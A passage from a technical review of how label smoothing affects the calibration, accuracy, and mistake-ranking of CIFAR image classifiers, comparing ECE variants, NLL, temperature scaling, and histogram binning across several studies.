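|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.7 | 35.6 | 44.3 | 26.1 |
| ResNet-110 | 44.3 | 45.7 | 55.9 | 36.2 |
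| Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 48.2 | 24.9 | 49.4 | 23.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 45.2 | 45.5 | 56.3 | 43.6 |

Label smoothing barely changed the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin for three of the four CIFAR-10 networks tested by Mukhoti and colleagues, but it reduced that gap for all four CIFAR-100 networks. Individual values are noisy because the measure does not weight bins by the number of images they hold, and the lower bins of an accurate CIFAR-10 network may hold only a few dozen.

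Anyone who uses the scores needs to know at which confidence levels the model is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a doctor checks every diagnosis below 70% confidence. Underconfidence at 95% doesn't change which cases the doctor checks, because those cases stay above the threshold. Overconfidence on uncertain images could push some doubtful cases above it, so the doctor wouldn't check some of the cases that most need checking.

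### How the bins affect the result

ECE can miss much of the error when a network is underconfident on some images and overconfident on others. Suppose 1,000 predictions all fall in the top bin, from 93.3% to 100%.

| Group | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 94% | 450 (90%) | 4 points too high |
| B | 500 | 96% | 500 (100%) | 4 points too low |
| Whole bin | 1,000 | 95% | 950 (95%) | 0 |

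Every score is four points off, but the bin's mean confidence equals its accuracy, so the ECE is zero. If the boundary lay at 95%, the two groups would be in separate bins and the ECE would be 4 points.

Smoothed CIFAR-10 networks are especially prone to this. With α = 0.05, the target of about 0.95 lies inside the top bin, so a large share of the predictions should fall there. A common remedy is adaptive ECE, also called equal-mass ECE, which sets the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. With 15 bins and 10,000 test images, each bin holds about 667, and the crowded range near the target is split into several narrow bins instead of one wide one. The CIFAR-10 values by both methods follow, in percentage points.

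| Network | One-hot, equal width | One-hot, equal mass | Smoothed, equal width | Smoothed, equal mass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.35 | 4.33 | 2.96 | 3.89 | Mukhoti and colleagues |
| ResNet-110 | 4.41 | 4.40 | 2.09 | 4.44 | Mukhoti and colleagues |
| Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 3.23 | 3.23 | 4.26 | 4.27 | Mukhoti and colleagues |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.52 | 4.51 | 1.88 | 4.42 | Mukhoti and colleagues |
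| ResNet-50 | 5.85 | 5.84 | 2.79 | 3.85 | Liu and colleagues |
| ResNet-101 | 5.74 | 5.73 | 3.56 | 4.68 | Liu and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 5.85 | 5.84 | 3.59 | 4.09 | Bahavan and colleagues |
| ResNet-101 | 5.74 | 5.73 | 3.07 | 4.18 | Bahavan and colleagues |

For one-hot networks, the two methods agree to within 0.02 points. These networks are overconfident nearly everywhere, so there is almost no underconfidence to cancel the overconfidence within a bin, and the bin edges don't matter. The two methods also give nearly equal values for the smoothed Wide-ResNet, which fits the earlier inference that it was underconfident almost everywhere.

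For the other smoothed networks, the error is higher with equal-mass bins than with equal-width bins, and more than twice as high for ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121. Averaged over the four CIFAR-10 networks of Mukhoti and colleagues, smoothing cut the equal-width ECE from 4.13 points to 2.80, but the equal-mass ECE rose slightly, from 4.12 to 4.26. In the results of Liu and colleagues, smoothing still cut the equal-mass ECE of ResNet-50 from 5.84 points to 3.85, about two thirds of the improvement measured with equal-width bins.

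On CIFAR-100, the improvement appears with both equal-width and equal-mass bins. The smoothed networks of Mukhoti and colleagues had equal-mass errors between 5.10 and 12.83 points, all within 0.3 points of the equal-width values and far below the one-hot errors of 15 to 21 points. The two measures differ most for the ResNet-101 of Bahavan and colleagues, at 6.08 points with equal-width bins and 8.87 with equal-mass bins, but even the higher value is well below its one-hot error of 12.94.

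Equal-mass bins also miss some errors. Suppose a network gives two images 95% confidence, but is really 99% likely to be right about one and 91% likely to be right about the other. Images with the same confidence always fall in the same bin or in neighbouring ones, so no choice of bins will reveal these errors. Horowitz and Gal define a pointwise calibration error to capture them, which is the gap between confidence and the true chance of being right on a single image. Researchers can reason about this error but can't measure it directly on CIFAR.

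Small samples cause the opposite problem. ECE adds up absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so random variation in the test images makes it positive even for a perfectly calibrated network. In a bin of 667 predictions that are each 80% likely to be right, the measured accuracy will differ from 80% by about 1.2 points on average. An ECE near one point on CIFAR-100, such as the 1.39 that Horowitz and Gal measured for their smoothed ResNet-50, may therefore be hard to distinguish from that of a perfectly calibrated network.

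### Classwise error, log-likelihood and Brier score

ECE uses only the score of the predicted class. Classwise ECE bins the scores of every class separately and averages over the classes, so it also measures whether images with a 5% score for "dog" are dogs 5% of the time. In the experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues, classwise ECE showed the same pattern as ordinary ECE. Smoothing improved it for seven of the eight networks, for example from 0.45 points to 0.29 for DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100, and worsened it for the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, from 0.68 to 0.80. The values are small because most classes have scores near zero for most images.

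Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score need no bins, and both depend on accuracy as well as calibration. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the class scores and the one-hot label. Horowitz and Gal prefer NLL to ECE for choosing α and other settings, because ECE can be low even when the class scores carry little information, so their chosen α may not have the lowest ECE. The table below shows their results, with the one-hot value first in each cell and lower values better throughout.

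| Setting | ECE (points) | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2.46 → 3.98 | 0.2065 → 0.2285 | 0.0953 → 0.0872 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 2.75 → 1.64 | 0.1972 → 0.1838 | 0.0782 → 0.0750 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 5.90 → 1.39 | 0.8782 → 0.8966 | 0.3447 → 0.3430 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 8.19 → 3.41 | 0.8785 → 0.8388 | 0.3321 → 0.3162 |

For both ResNet-50s, smoothing improved some measures and worsened others. On CIFAR-100, it cut ECE by three quarters but made NLL slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, it made ECE and NLL worse but improved the Brier score, probably in part because accuracy rose by almost a point. Müller and colleagues saw a similar conflict in machine translation, where smoothing improved ECE but worsened NLL.

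The results of Mukhoti and colleagues show the opposite conflict. Smoothing lowered NLL for all eight of their networks, including the Wide-ResNet whose ECE got worse, where NLL fell from 0.268 to 0.217.

For example, suppose a network trained on one-hot labels gives 99.9% to each of 9,500 correct answers and only 0.01% to the true class on each of 500 mistakes, and smoothing with α = 0.05 changes these scores to 95.5% and 0.5%. The loss on each correct answer rises by 0.045, or about 430 in total. The loss on each mistake falls from 9.2 to 5.3, or about 1,960 in total. Average NLL therefore falls by 0.15, even though the network is now somewhat underconfident on everything it gets right. The NLL of Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-50 fell by a similar amount on CIFAR-10, from 0.412 to 0.277.

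The reduction in NLL from smoothing depends on the network making many mistakes with extreme confidence. Horowitz and Gal kept the epoch with the lowest held-out loss, so their one-hot networks probably made fewer such mistakes. Their one-hot ResNet-50 had an NLL of 0.207 on CIFAR-10, half that of the earlier network. Smoothing then had less loss to remove from mistakes, but it still raised the loss on correct answers.

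Mukhoti and colleagues also used the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in ECE. They drew 1,000 random resamples of the test images, recalculated ECE for each and took the range that contained 90% of the values. This range reflects the choice of test images but not the randomness of training, because every resample is evaluated with the same trained network. Repeated training runs, like those by Wang and colleagues and by Horowitz and Gal, are better evidence for general claims about smoothing.

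### The effect on accuracy

Smoothing has little consistent effect on CIFAR accuracy. Of the 16 comparisons in the first table that give accuracy with and without smoothing, smoothing raised accuracy in five and lowered it in eleven. The largest gain was 1.7 points, for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 of Liu and colleagues, and the largest loss was 0.9 points, for the CIFAR-100 ResNet-32 of Wang and colleagues.

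Most of the differences are below one point and could be due to chance. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.2 points for an accuracy near 95% and about 0.4 points for one near 76%. Training adds more variation. For the ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, the standard deviation between runs was 0.43 points with one-hot labels and 0.67 with smoothing.

Chance may not fully explain the studies' different effects of smoothing on accuracy. Smoothing lowered accuracy for seven of Mukhoti and colleagues' eight networks, which were trained for 350 epochs, and raised it for three of Horowitz and Gal's four, for which they picked an earlier epoch. Bahavan and colleagues report an average accuracy of 79.69% with smoothing and 78.74% without, over two networks and three datasets, but they again copied the one-hot accuracies from the 2023 paper.

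Besides ordinary accuracy, which counts only the top answer, Mukhoti and colleagues measured how often the true class was among the five highest scores on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing did worse on this second measure every time.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, one-hot | Top-5 accuracy, smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.77% | 92.86% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.79% | 92.27% |
| Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 93.96% | 93.18% |
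| DenseNet-121 | 91.33% | 89.51% |

Smoothing lowered the DenseNet-121's top-5 accuracy by 1.8 points, even though it raised ordinary accuracy by half a point. This fits the finding that smoothing removes information about how much an image resembles each of the wrong classes. When the network's first answer is wrong, that information helps to put the true class second or third. But on Tiny-ImageNet, smoothing raised the ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy from 74.24% to 76.15%, and its ordinary accuracy by a similar amount.

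## Whether smoothing still helps after temperature scaling

Label smoothing lowers ECE mainly by making a network less confident. Temperature scaling does the same after training, without affecting accuracy. A lower ECE than an uncorrected one-hot network is therefore weak evidence for smoothing. It is fairer to temperature-scale both networks on held-out images before measuring their ECE. On CIFAR, one-hot training does better in most such comparisons, but the margins are often small, and a reanalysis of one set of networks reversed several of the results.

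### Why one-hot networks need a higher temperature

The best temperature is roughly the logit gap a network produces divided by the gap at which its confidence would match its accuracy. With ten classes and equal wrong logits, a confidence of 95% requires a gap of 5.14 between the top logit and the others. A network trained on one-hot labels that predicts with 99.99% confidence has a gap of 11.4. If it is right 95% of the time, the temperature should be 11.4 / 5.14, or 2.2. Label smoothing with α = 0.05 has a target gap of 5.25, which gives a temperature of 1.02 at the same accuracy. With α = 0.1, the target gap is 4.51 and the temperature is 0.88, which raises confidence because it is below 1.

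With a hundred classes and 76% accuracy, confidence matches accuracy at a logit gap of 5.75. The same calculation gives a temperature of 2.4 for a one-hot network at 99.99% confidence and 1.3 for a network at the smoothed optimum for α = 0.05. The calculation simplifies by assuming that every image has the same gap, but its results are close to the temperatures that Mukhoti and colleagues found by search.

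| Dataset | Network | Best T, one-hot | Best T, smoothed | ECE after correction, one-hot | ECE after correction, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.09 | 2.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.31 | 1.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.42 | 4.01 |
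| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 4.43 | 5.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.88 | 4.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.27 | 7.52 |

A best temperature close to 1 shows only that no single multiplier on the logits would improve calibration much. Mukhoti and colleagues take it as a sign that the model is already calibrated, but the smoothed Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100 had a best temperature of exactly 1 and still had an ECE of 4.84 points.

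### The case against smoothing

After temperature scaling, one-hot training had a lower ECE than label smoothing in all eight pairs. For the DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100, scaling cut the one-hot ECE from 20.98 points to 4.27, but the smoothed ECE only from 12.89 to 7.52. One-hot training also did better in all eight pairs with equal-mass bins. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, for example, its ECE was 1.99 points, compared with 4.44 for smoothing. Classwise ECE was lower with one-hot training in every pair except the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where it was 0.22 with one-hot training and 0.21 with smoothing.

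Wang and colleagues corrected the confidence of their ResNet-32s with temperature scaling and, separately, with histogram binning. For temperature scaling, they tried values of T from 0.01 to 10 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that worked best on held-out images. Histogram binning sorts the held-out predictions into 15 bins by confidence. A new prediction's confidence is then replaced by the share of correct held-out predictions in its bin. This can lower confidence in one range and raise it in another, which a single T can't do, but it leaves at most 15 different confidence values. The table shows ECE averaged over five runs, including results for SVHN and for a small text network on 20 Newsgroups.

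| Dataset | Temperature scaling, one-hot | Temperature scaling, smoothed | Histogram binning, one-hot | Histogram binning, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.72 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 2.54 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.27 | 2.01 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 3.11 | 5.22 | 2.52 | 2.67 |

After temperature scaling, smoothing was clearly worse than one-hot training on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviations were below 0.2 points, and tied with it on CIFAR-100. After histogram binning, the CIFAR-10 difference shrank to about the size of the variation between runs, while smoothing was clearly worse on CIFAR-100. So even within one study, whether smoothing does harm on a given dataset depends on the correction.

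Wang and colleagues picked each α for the lowest ECE before correction. This may put smoothing at a disadvantage here, since the α that best offsets overconfidence is not necessarily the one that produces scores that can be corrected best. They report similar results for ResNet-110, a deeper network.

### Results that favour smoothing

After temperature scaling, one of the two CIFAR-10 networks tested by Liu and colleagues had a lower ECE with label smoothing than without it. The ResNet-50 had an ECE of 1.75 points with smoothing and 2.34 with one-hot labels. The ResNet-101 did worse with smoothing, at 2.71 points compared with 2.51.

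The ResNet-50 result is weak evidence for smoothing because the two networks were not equally accurate. The smoothed network classified 94.87% of test images correctly and the one-hot network only 93.20%, almost two points below the one-hot ResNet-50 of Mukhoti and colleagues. Both one-hot networks of Liu and colleagues also needed a temperature of 3.9, far above the 2.1 to 2.8 in the earlier experiments. The training schedules may partly explain these differences. Both teams trained for 350 epochs, but Liu and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.01 for the last 100, while Mukhoti and colleagues used 0.001. Smoothing had no advantage for the ResNet-101s, which were almost equally accurate. Liu and colleagues warn that results after scaling may depend heavily on the validation set.

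Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) present a stronger challenge in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, where they re-scored the networks that Mukhoti and colleagues had trained. They split the 10,000 test images in half, fitted the corrections on one half and measured ECE on the other. Their histogram binning used 20 bins and corrected the score of every class, not just the predicted one.

| Dataset | Network | Temperature scaling, one-hot | Temperature scaling, smoothed | Histogram binning, one-hot | Histogram binning, smoothed |
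|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 1.23 | 1.56 | 1.01 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 1.64 | 1.22 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 6.02 | 5.27 | 4.75 | 7.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 5.63 | 4.41 | 3.99 | 6.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 4.79 | 4.78 | 4.91 | 7.52 |
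| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 4.82 | 7.44 | 7.00 | 6.98 |

After temperature scaling, label smoothing had the lower ECE in six of the eight pairs, though the difference was negligible in one of those six. After histogram binning, one-hot training had the lower ECE in seven pairs and tied in the eighth.

The networks are the same, so the reversal must come from the choice of T, the choice of images, or both. Vasilev and D'yakonov chose T by minimizing NLL. Mukhoti and colleagues also tried this, but found that choosing the T with the lowest held-out ECE worked better, and reported those results. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, by Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, supports that choice. They replaced the hard edges between bins with gradual ones, which makes ECE smooth enough to minimize directly, and found that fitting T to this soft ECE consistently gave better calibration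 than fitting it to NLL. A T fitted to NLL may therefore have corrected the one-hot networks less well, and their ECE was higher in all eight cases in the reanalysis.

That can't explain why the smoothed networks did better in seven of eight cases in the reanalysis. A possible reason is that the original experiments tried temperatures only in steps of 0.1, which is coarse near T = 1. With ten classes, lowering T from 1.0 to 0.9 raises a 91% confidence by 3.4 points, compared with only 1.6 points when T goes from 2.3 to 2.2. The smoothed ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 stayed at T = 1, with an ECE of 2.09 points, and a temperature between 0.9 and 1.0 might have lowered it.

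A coarse search can't be the whole explanation, however, because Wang and colleagues used steps of 0.01 and still measured a large disadvantage for smoothing on CIFAR-10. The choice of images also matters. Before correction, the ECE values of Vasilev and D'yakonov were all within one point of the originals, but after correction many of the differences between one-hot and smoothed networks are smaller than one point. The ECE results after temperature scaling are too sensitive to such details to settle the dispute on their own.

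### Whether smoothed scores are harder to correct

Wang and colleagues attribute their results to a loss of information, which their logit histograms suggest. They argue that once a network starts to fit the hard images, smoothing still holds down its confidence on the easy ones, so the two groups end up with similar scores.

They also tracked the lowest ECE that temperature scaling could reach at each epoch, choosing T on the test images so that a poor choice of T could not affect the result. For smoothed networks on CIFAR-10, this best-case ECE began to climb around epoch 10. On CIFAR-100 it tended to climb after epoch 100, when the learning rate fell by a factor of ten. A larger α gave a higher ECE and an earlier, steeper climb. The smoothed networks therefore became harder to correct with temperature scaling as training went on, and the problem was not just a poor match to their held-out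 images.

A single temperature can't repair such scores. Suppose a classifier sorts images into ten classes, and it gets 98% right on the easy half of the images and 70% right on the hard half.

| | Logit gap, easy and hard | Confidence before correction | Best T | Confidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot network | 12.2 and 6.1 | 99.995% and 98% | 2.0 | 98% and 70% |
| Smoothed network | 4.5 and 4.1 | 91% and 87% | 1.1 | 86% and 82% |

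The one-hot network is badly overconfident on the hard images, but its logit gap is twice as large on easy images as on hard ones, which is the ratio needed to match the true accuracies. Halving both gaps, with a temperature of 2, therefore makes confidence match accuracy on both groups. The smoothed network's gaps differ by only a tenth. Dividing them by 1.1 brings its average confidence to 84%, which matches its average accuracy, but leaves confidence 12 points too low on the easy images and 12 points too high on the hard ones, and no other temperature would correct both.

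ECE wouldn't reveal this failure, because both scores fall in the bin from 80% to 86.7% and their errors cancel. A tie in ECE after correction, like the one on CIFAR-100, could therefore hide a loss of information.

In the example, a more flexible correction could still calibrate the smoothed scores, because the easy images score slightly higher than the hard ones. Histogram binning with narrow enough bins would map 91% to 98% and 87% to 70%. Something similar may have happened on CIFAR-10, where histogram binning left the smoothed ResNet-32 with an ECE of 0.94 points instead of 2.54. Evidently, some of the error that temperature scaling couldn't fix was due to the shape of its correction. But a low ECE after binning doesn't prove that the information survived either, since even uninformative scores can be calibrated.

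NLL is a better test, because the loss that remains after a good correction reflects how well the scores tell the classes apart. The NLL results are also much more consistent. For all eight networks that Mukhoti and colleagues tested, smoothing gave a lower NLL than one-hot training before temperature scaling and a higher one afterward. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut the one-hot NLL from 0.412 to 0.204, while the NLL with smoothing stayed at 0.277.

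Lower accuracy explains only part of the difference. The smoothed DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 was slightly more accurate than its one-hot counterpart, but its corrected NLL was higher, at 1.363 against 1.192.

The reanalysis by Vasilev and D'yakonov reversed the ECE results but not the NLL results. One-hot training still had a lower NLL in all eight pairs after temperature scaling. They also tried vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and, in one version, its own offset. The version with offsets lowered the NLL of the smoothed ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from 0.292 to 0.280, but the one-hot network reached 0.203. One-hot training again had the lower NLL in all eight pairs, so the smoothed networks' higher NLL is not only due to the limits of a single temperature. However, all eight pairs come from one team's training runs at one smoothing strength.

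### The worst bin after correction

After temperature scaling, the maximum calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin) was also higher with smoothing in every pair, in both the original measurements and the reanalysis. The table gives this error in percentage points. Mukhoti and colleagues used all 10,000 test images, and Vasilev and D'yakonov used 5,000 of them.

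| Dataset | Network | 10,000 images, one-hot | 10,000 images, smoothed | 5,000 images, one-hot | 5,000 images, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 20.6 | 40.5 | 20.5 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 30.0 | 45.7 | 25.1 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 26.6 | 37.5 | 30.0 | 31.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 32.5 | 53.6 | 22.3 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 12.8 | 18.6 | 16.3 | 23.6 |
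| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 22.7 | 30.5 | 24.8 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 14.2 | 23.8 | 16.0 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 21.6 | 30.0 | 28.7 | 60.4 |

The individual values of the maximum calibration error are not very reliable. The two teams measured 40.5 and 74.7 points for the same smoothed ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The low-confidence bins of an accurate network may be almost empty. If a bin holds a single image with 25% confidence and the network classifies it correctly, the gap is 75 points. In a bin of four predictions that are each 50% likely to be right, the measured accuracy differs from 50% by 19 points on average. The maximum calibration error is the largest of these noisy gaps. Small changes in T also affect it, because they move images across bin edges.

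The direction of the difference is more credible, partly because it has a plausible explanation. The best T for a smoothed CIFAR-10 network is usually below 1, because most of its predictions are underconfident. But a T below 1 raises confidence on every image, including the doubtful ones where confidence is already too high. In the original measurements, temperature scaling increased the maximum error, meaning the error in the worst bin, for three of the four smoothed CIFAR-10 networks and left the fourth, with T = 1, unchanged. The Wide-ResNet's maximum error rose from 24.9 points to 37.5. For the one-hot networks, temperature scaling reduced the maximum error in all eight cases.

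### Held-out data

Temperature scaling needs labelled held-out images, so smoothing seems to suit cases where labelled images are scarce, or where somebody else will use the network without correcting its confidence.

On CIFAR this advantage is small. Wang and colleagues varied the held-out set from 1,000 to 5,000 images and found that temperature scaling reached a low ECE even with few images, as expected for a method that fits only one number, while histogram binning needed more. They report that one-hot training kept its lead across these sizes with both methods. Tuning α also requires held-out images, and it takes far more computation than tuning T.

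Temperature scaling with a T well above 1 lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and Mukhoti and colleagues warn that it can leave a network underconfident in general.

### Shifted images

A more serious objection is that T suits only images like those used to choose it. If a camera changes or a photograph is blurred, accuracy usually falls, and a T fitted to clean images will then be too low. Karandikar and colleagues tested networks trained on one-hot labels on CIFAR test images corrupted at five levels of severity, and found that ECE rose with severity even after temperature scaling. Choosing T by soft ECE instead of NLL helped, particularly on the corrupted images. Across their experiments, networks trained with losses designed for calibration stayed better calibrated under corruption than networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy and then temperature-scaled, but the researchers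 did not test label smoothing.

Mukhoti and colleagues did include smoothing in a related test. They checked whether two networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave scores with higher entropy for shifted images than for ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The shifted images were either SVHN house numbers or CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy noise. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random shifted image has higher entropy than a random ordinary one, so 50% is no better than guessing. These are the results after temperature scaling.

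| Shifted images | Network | One-hot | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | ResNet-110 | 59.7% | 68.7% |
| House numbers | Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 97.6% | 84.7% |
| Noisy CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 75.2% | 72.2% |
| Noisy CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 80.7% | 71.2% |

Label smoothing did worse in three of the four cases. Temperature scaling changed the label-smoothing results by less than 0.1 points and the one-hot results by at most 2.4 points. The test doesn't measure calibration, but a network that can't distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones has no basis for being less confident on the unfamiliar ones.

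The broadest evidence on how smoothing affects calibration under shift comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight datasets with realistic changes between training and test images, such as a different hospital scanner, tissue staining method or wildlife camera location. None of the datasets is CIFAR, and the number of classes ranges from 2 to 345. They fixed the smoothing strength at 0.05 because it can't be tuned for a shift that isn't known in advance.

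Without correction after training, combining label smoothing with entropy regularization (the confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues) gave the best calibration on shifted images. For networks trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight datasets. On Living17 and Entity30, two sets of everyday photographs, its ECE was half that of ordinary cross-entropy. Smoothing alone gave less consistent results.

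The advantage disappeared after correction. No training loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy on shifted images, and Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that calibrating during training is unnecessary when a correction follows. The advantage probably came from lower confidence overall. Correction on unshifted images undoes this by raising the confidence of any network that is underconfident on them.

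Changing the held-out set helped more. Before fitting the correction, Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task and equal in number to about 10% of the held-out images. This improved calibration under shift for every training loss, although it sometimes worsened calibration on unshifted images. The same pattern held for classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models. For ensembles, which average the scores of several networks, ordinary temperature scaling of each network before averaging worked better.

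## How smoothing affects the ranking of right and wrong predictions

In selective classification, a network answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the image to a person. We can set the threshold on held-out images, so scores that are all too high do little harm, but wrong answers must get lower scores than right ones. Label smoothing usually makes this ranking worse, even when it improves calibration.

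### How to measure a ranking

Suppose a network classifies five photographs, sorted here by confidence. In each row, coverage is the share of photographs the network answers if the confidence threshold is just below that row's confidence, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | right | 20% | 0% |
| 90% | right | 40% | 0% |
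| 80% | wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 70% | right | 80% | 25% |
| 60% | wrong | 100% | 40% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the last column against the one before it. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverage levels, 19.7% in this example. If the third and fourth photographs swapped places, the risk at 60% coverage would be zero and the AURC would fall to 13%, the lowest possible value for a network with this accuracy.

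Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example, the right answer has higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 83%. Unlike AURC, AUROC doesn't depend directly on how many answers are wrong.

If the network instead gave all five photographs a confidence of 60%, its overall accuracy, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be only 50%. Conversely, Xia and colleagues describe a network that computes the true probability of each answer but reports it raised to the power of 1,000. Its confidence would be far too low on almost every image, but the order would be perfect.

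Calibration and ranking conflict to some extent. At 80% confidence, a calibrated network gets one answer in five wrong, whereas a perfect ranking would put all of those wrong answers below every right one. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* that ECE can't detect wrong answers given with as much confidence as right ones, because it averages over each bin.

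### Measurements on CIFAR

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether methods that improve calibration also help catch mistakes. They trained six kinds of network for 200 epochs with one-hot labels and with smoothing at α = 0.05, and averaged three runs of each. The last column gives the share of wrong answers a network accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the right ones. Lower values are better for every measure except AUROC, and each cell gives the one-hot value first.

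| Dataset | Network | AUROC | AURC | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 90.8% → 81.9% | 0.99% → 2.45% | 45.0% → 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet | 93.2% → 85.3% | 0.49% → 1.67% | 32.9% → 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 92.9% → 84.5% | 0.62% → 1.94% | 38.2% → 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvMixer | 92.0% → 86.0% | 0.83% → 1.85% | 42.3% → 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-v2 | 92.3% → 88.9% | 0.97% → 1.45% | 45.6% → 46.2% |
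| CIFAR-10 | EfficientNet | 90.2% → 87.7% | 1.62% → 2.46% | 53.4% → 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 85.0% → 82.9% | 9.39% → 11.12% | 66.0% → 63.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet | 87.8% → 86.8% | 5.20% → 5.83% | 59.2% → 58.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 86.5% → 85.3% | 6.74% → 7.62% | 61.6% → 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet-v2 | 86.0% → 85.0% | 9.00% → 9.26% | 65.6% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | EfficientNet | 85.2% → 84.6% | 10.99% → 11.65% | 67.3% → 65.8% |

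Smoothing lowered the AUROC and raised the AURC in every row. For ConvMixer on CIFAR-100, it raised the AURC from 7.70% to 8.35% and the share of wrong answers accepted from 63.6% to 66.5%.

Nearly all of the increase in AURC from 0.99% to 2.45% comes from a worse ranking, because the accuracy of the two ResNet-110s on CIFAR-10 would have allowed both to reach an AURC as low as about 0.2%.

The main result in smoothing's favour is in the last column, where smoothed networks accepted fewer wrong answers in six of the twelve pairs, though many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The AUROC seems to contradict this because the two measures depend on different parts of the ranking. A threshold that accepts 95% of right answers is low, and it rejects about the same share of mistakes with either kind of label. Smoothing does its harm above that threshold, where it ranks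 the remaining mistakes higher relative to right answers. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, a rough calculation from the table suggests that a typical mistake above the threshold was less confident than about 83% of the right answers with one-hot training, but only about 63% with smoothing. Smoothing would therefore make little difference to someone who abstains on just the most doubtful images, but someone who needs very few errors, and so answers only at the highest confidence, would do much worse with it.

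The harm was also much smaller on CIFAR-100, where AUROC fell by 0.5 to 2.2 points, compared with 2.5 to 8.9 on CIFAR-10. For MobileNet-v2 on CIFAR-100, the increase in AURC was smaller than the standard deviation between the one-hot runs. One possible reason is that networks fit CIFAR-10 more easily, and the tight clusters that smoothing produces leave less variation in the scores. But Zhu and colleagues used only one smoothing strength, so it's hard to separate the effect of the dataset from that of α.

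Zhu and colleagues also plotted the confidence of right and wrong answers separately for the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, and the two distributions overlapped more with smoothing. They report that smoothing raised the ECE of the correctly classified images taken alone, but this adds little evidence. Accuracy on those images is 100% by definition, so anything that lowers confidence must raise their ECE. Smoothing harmed the ranking in their tests on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet as well. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), again found that many popular calibration methods hinder the detection of mistakes more than they help it.

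### Temperature scaling and flatter solutions

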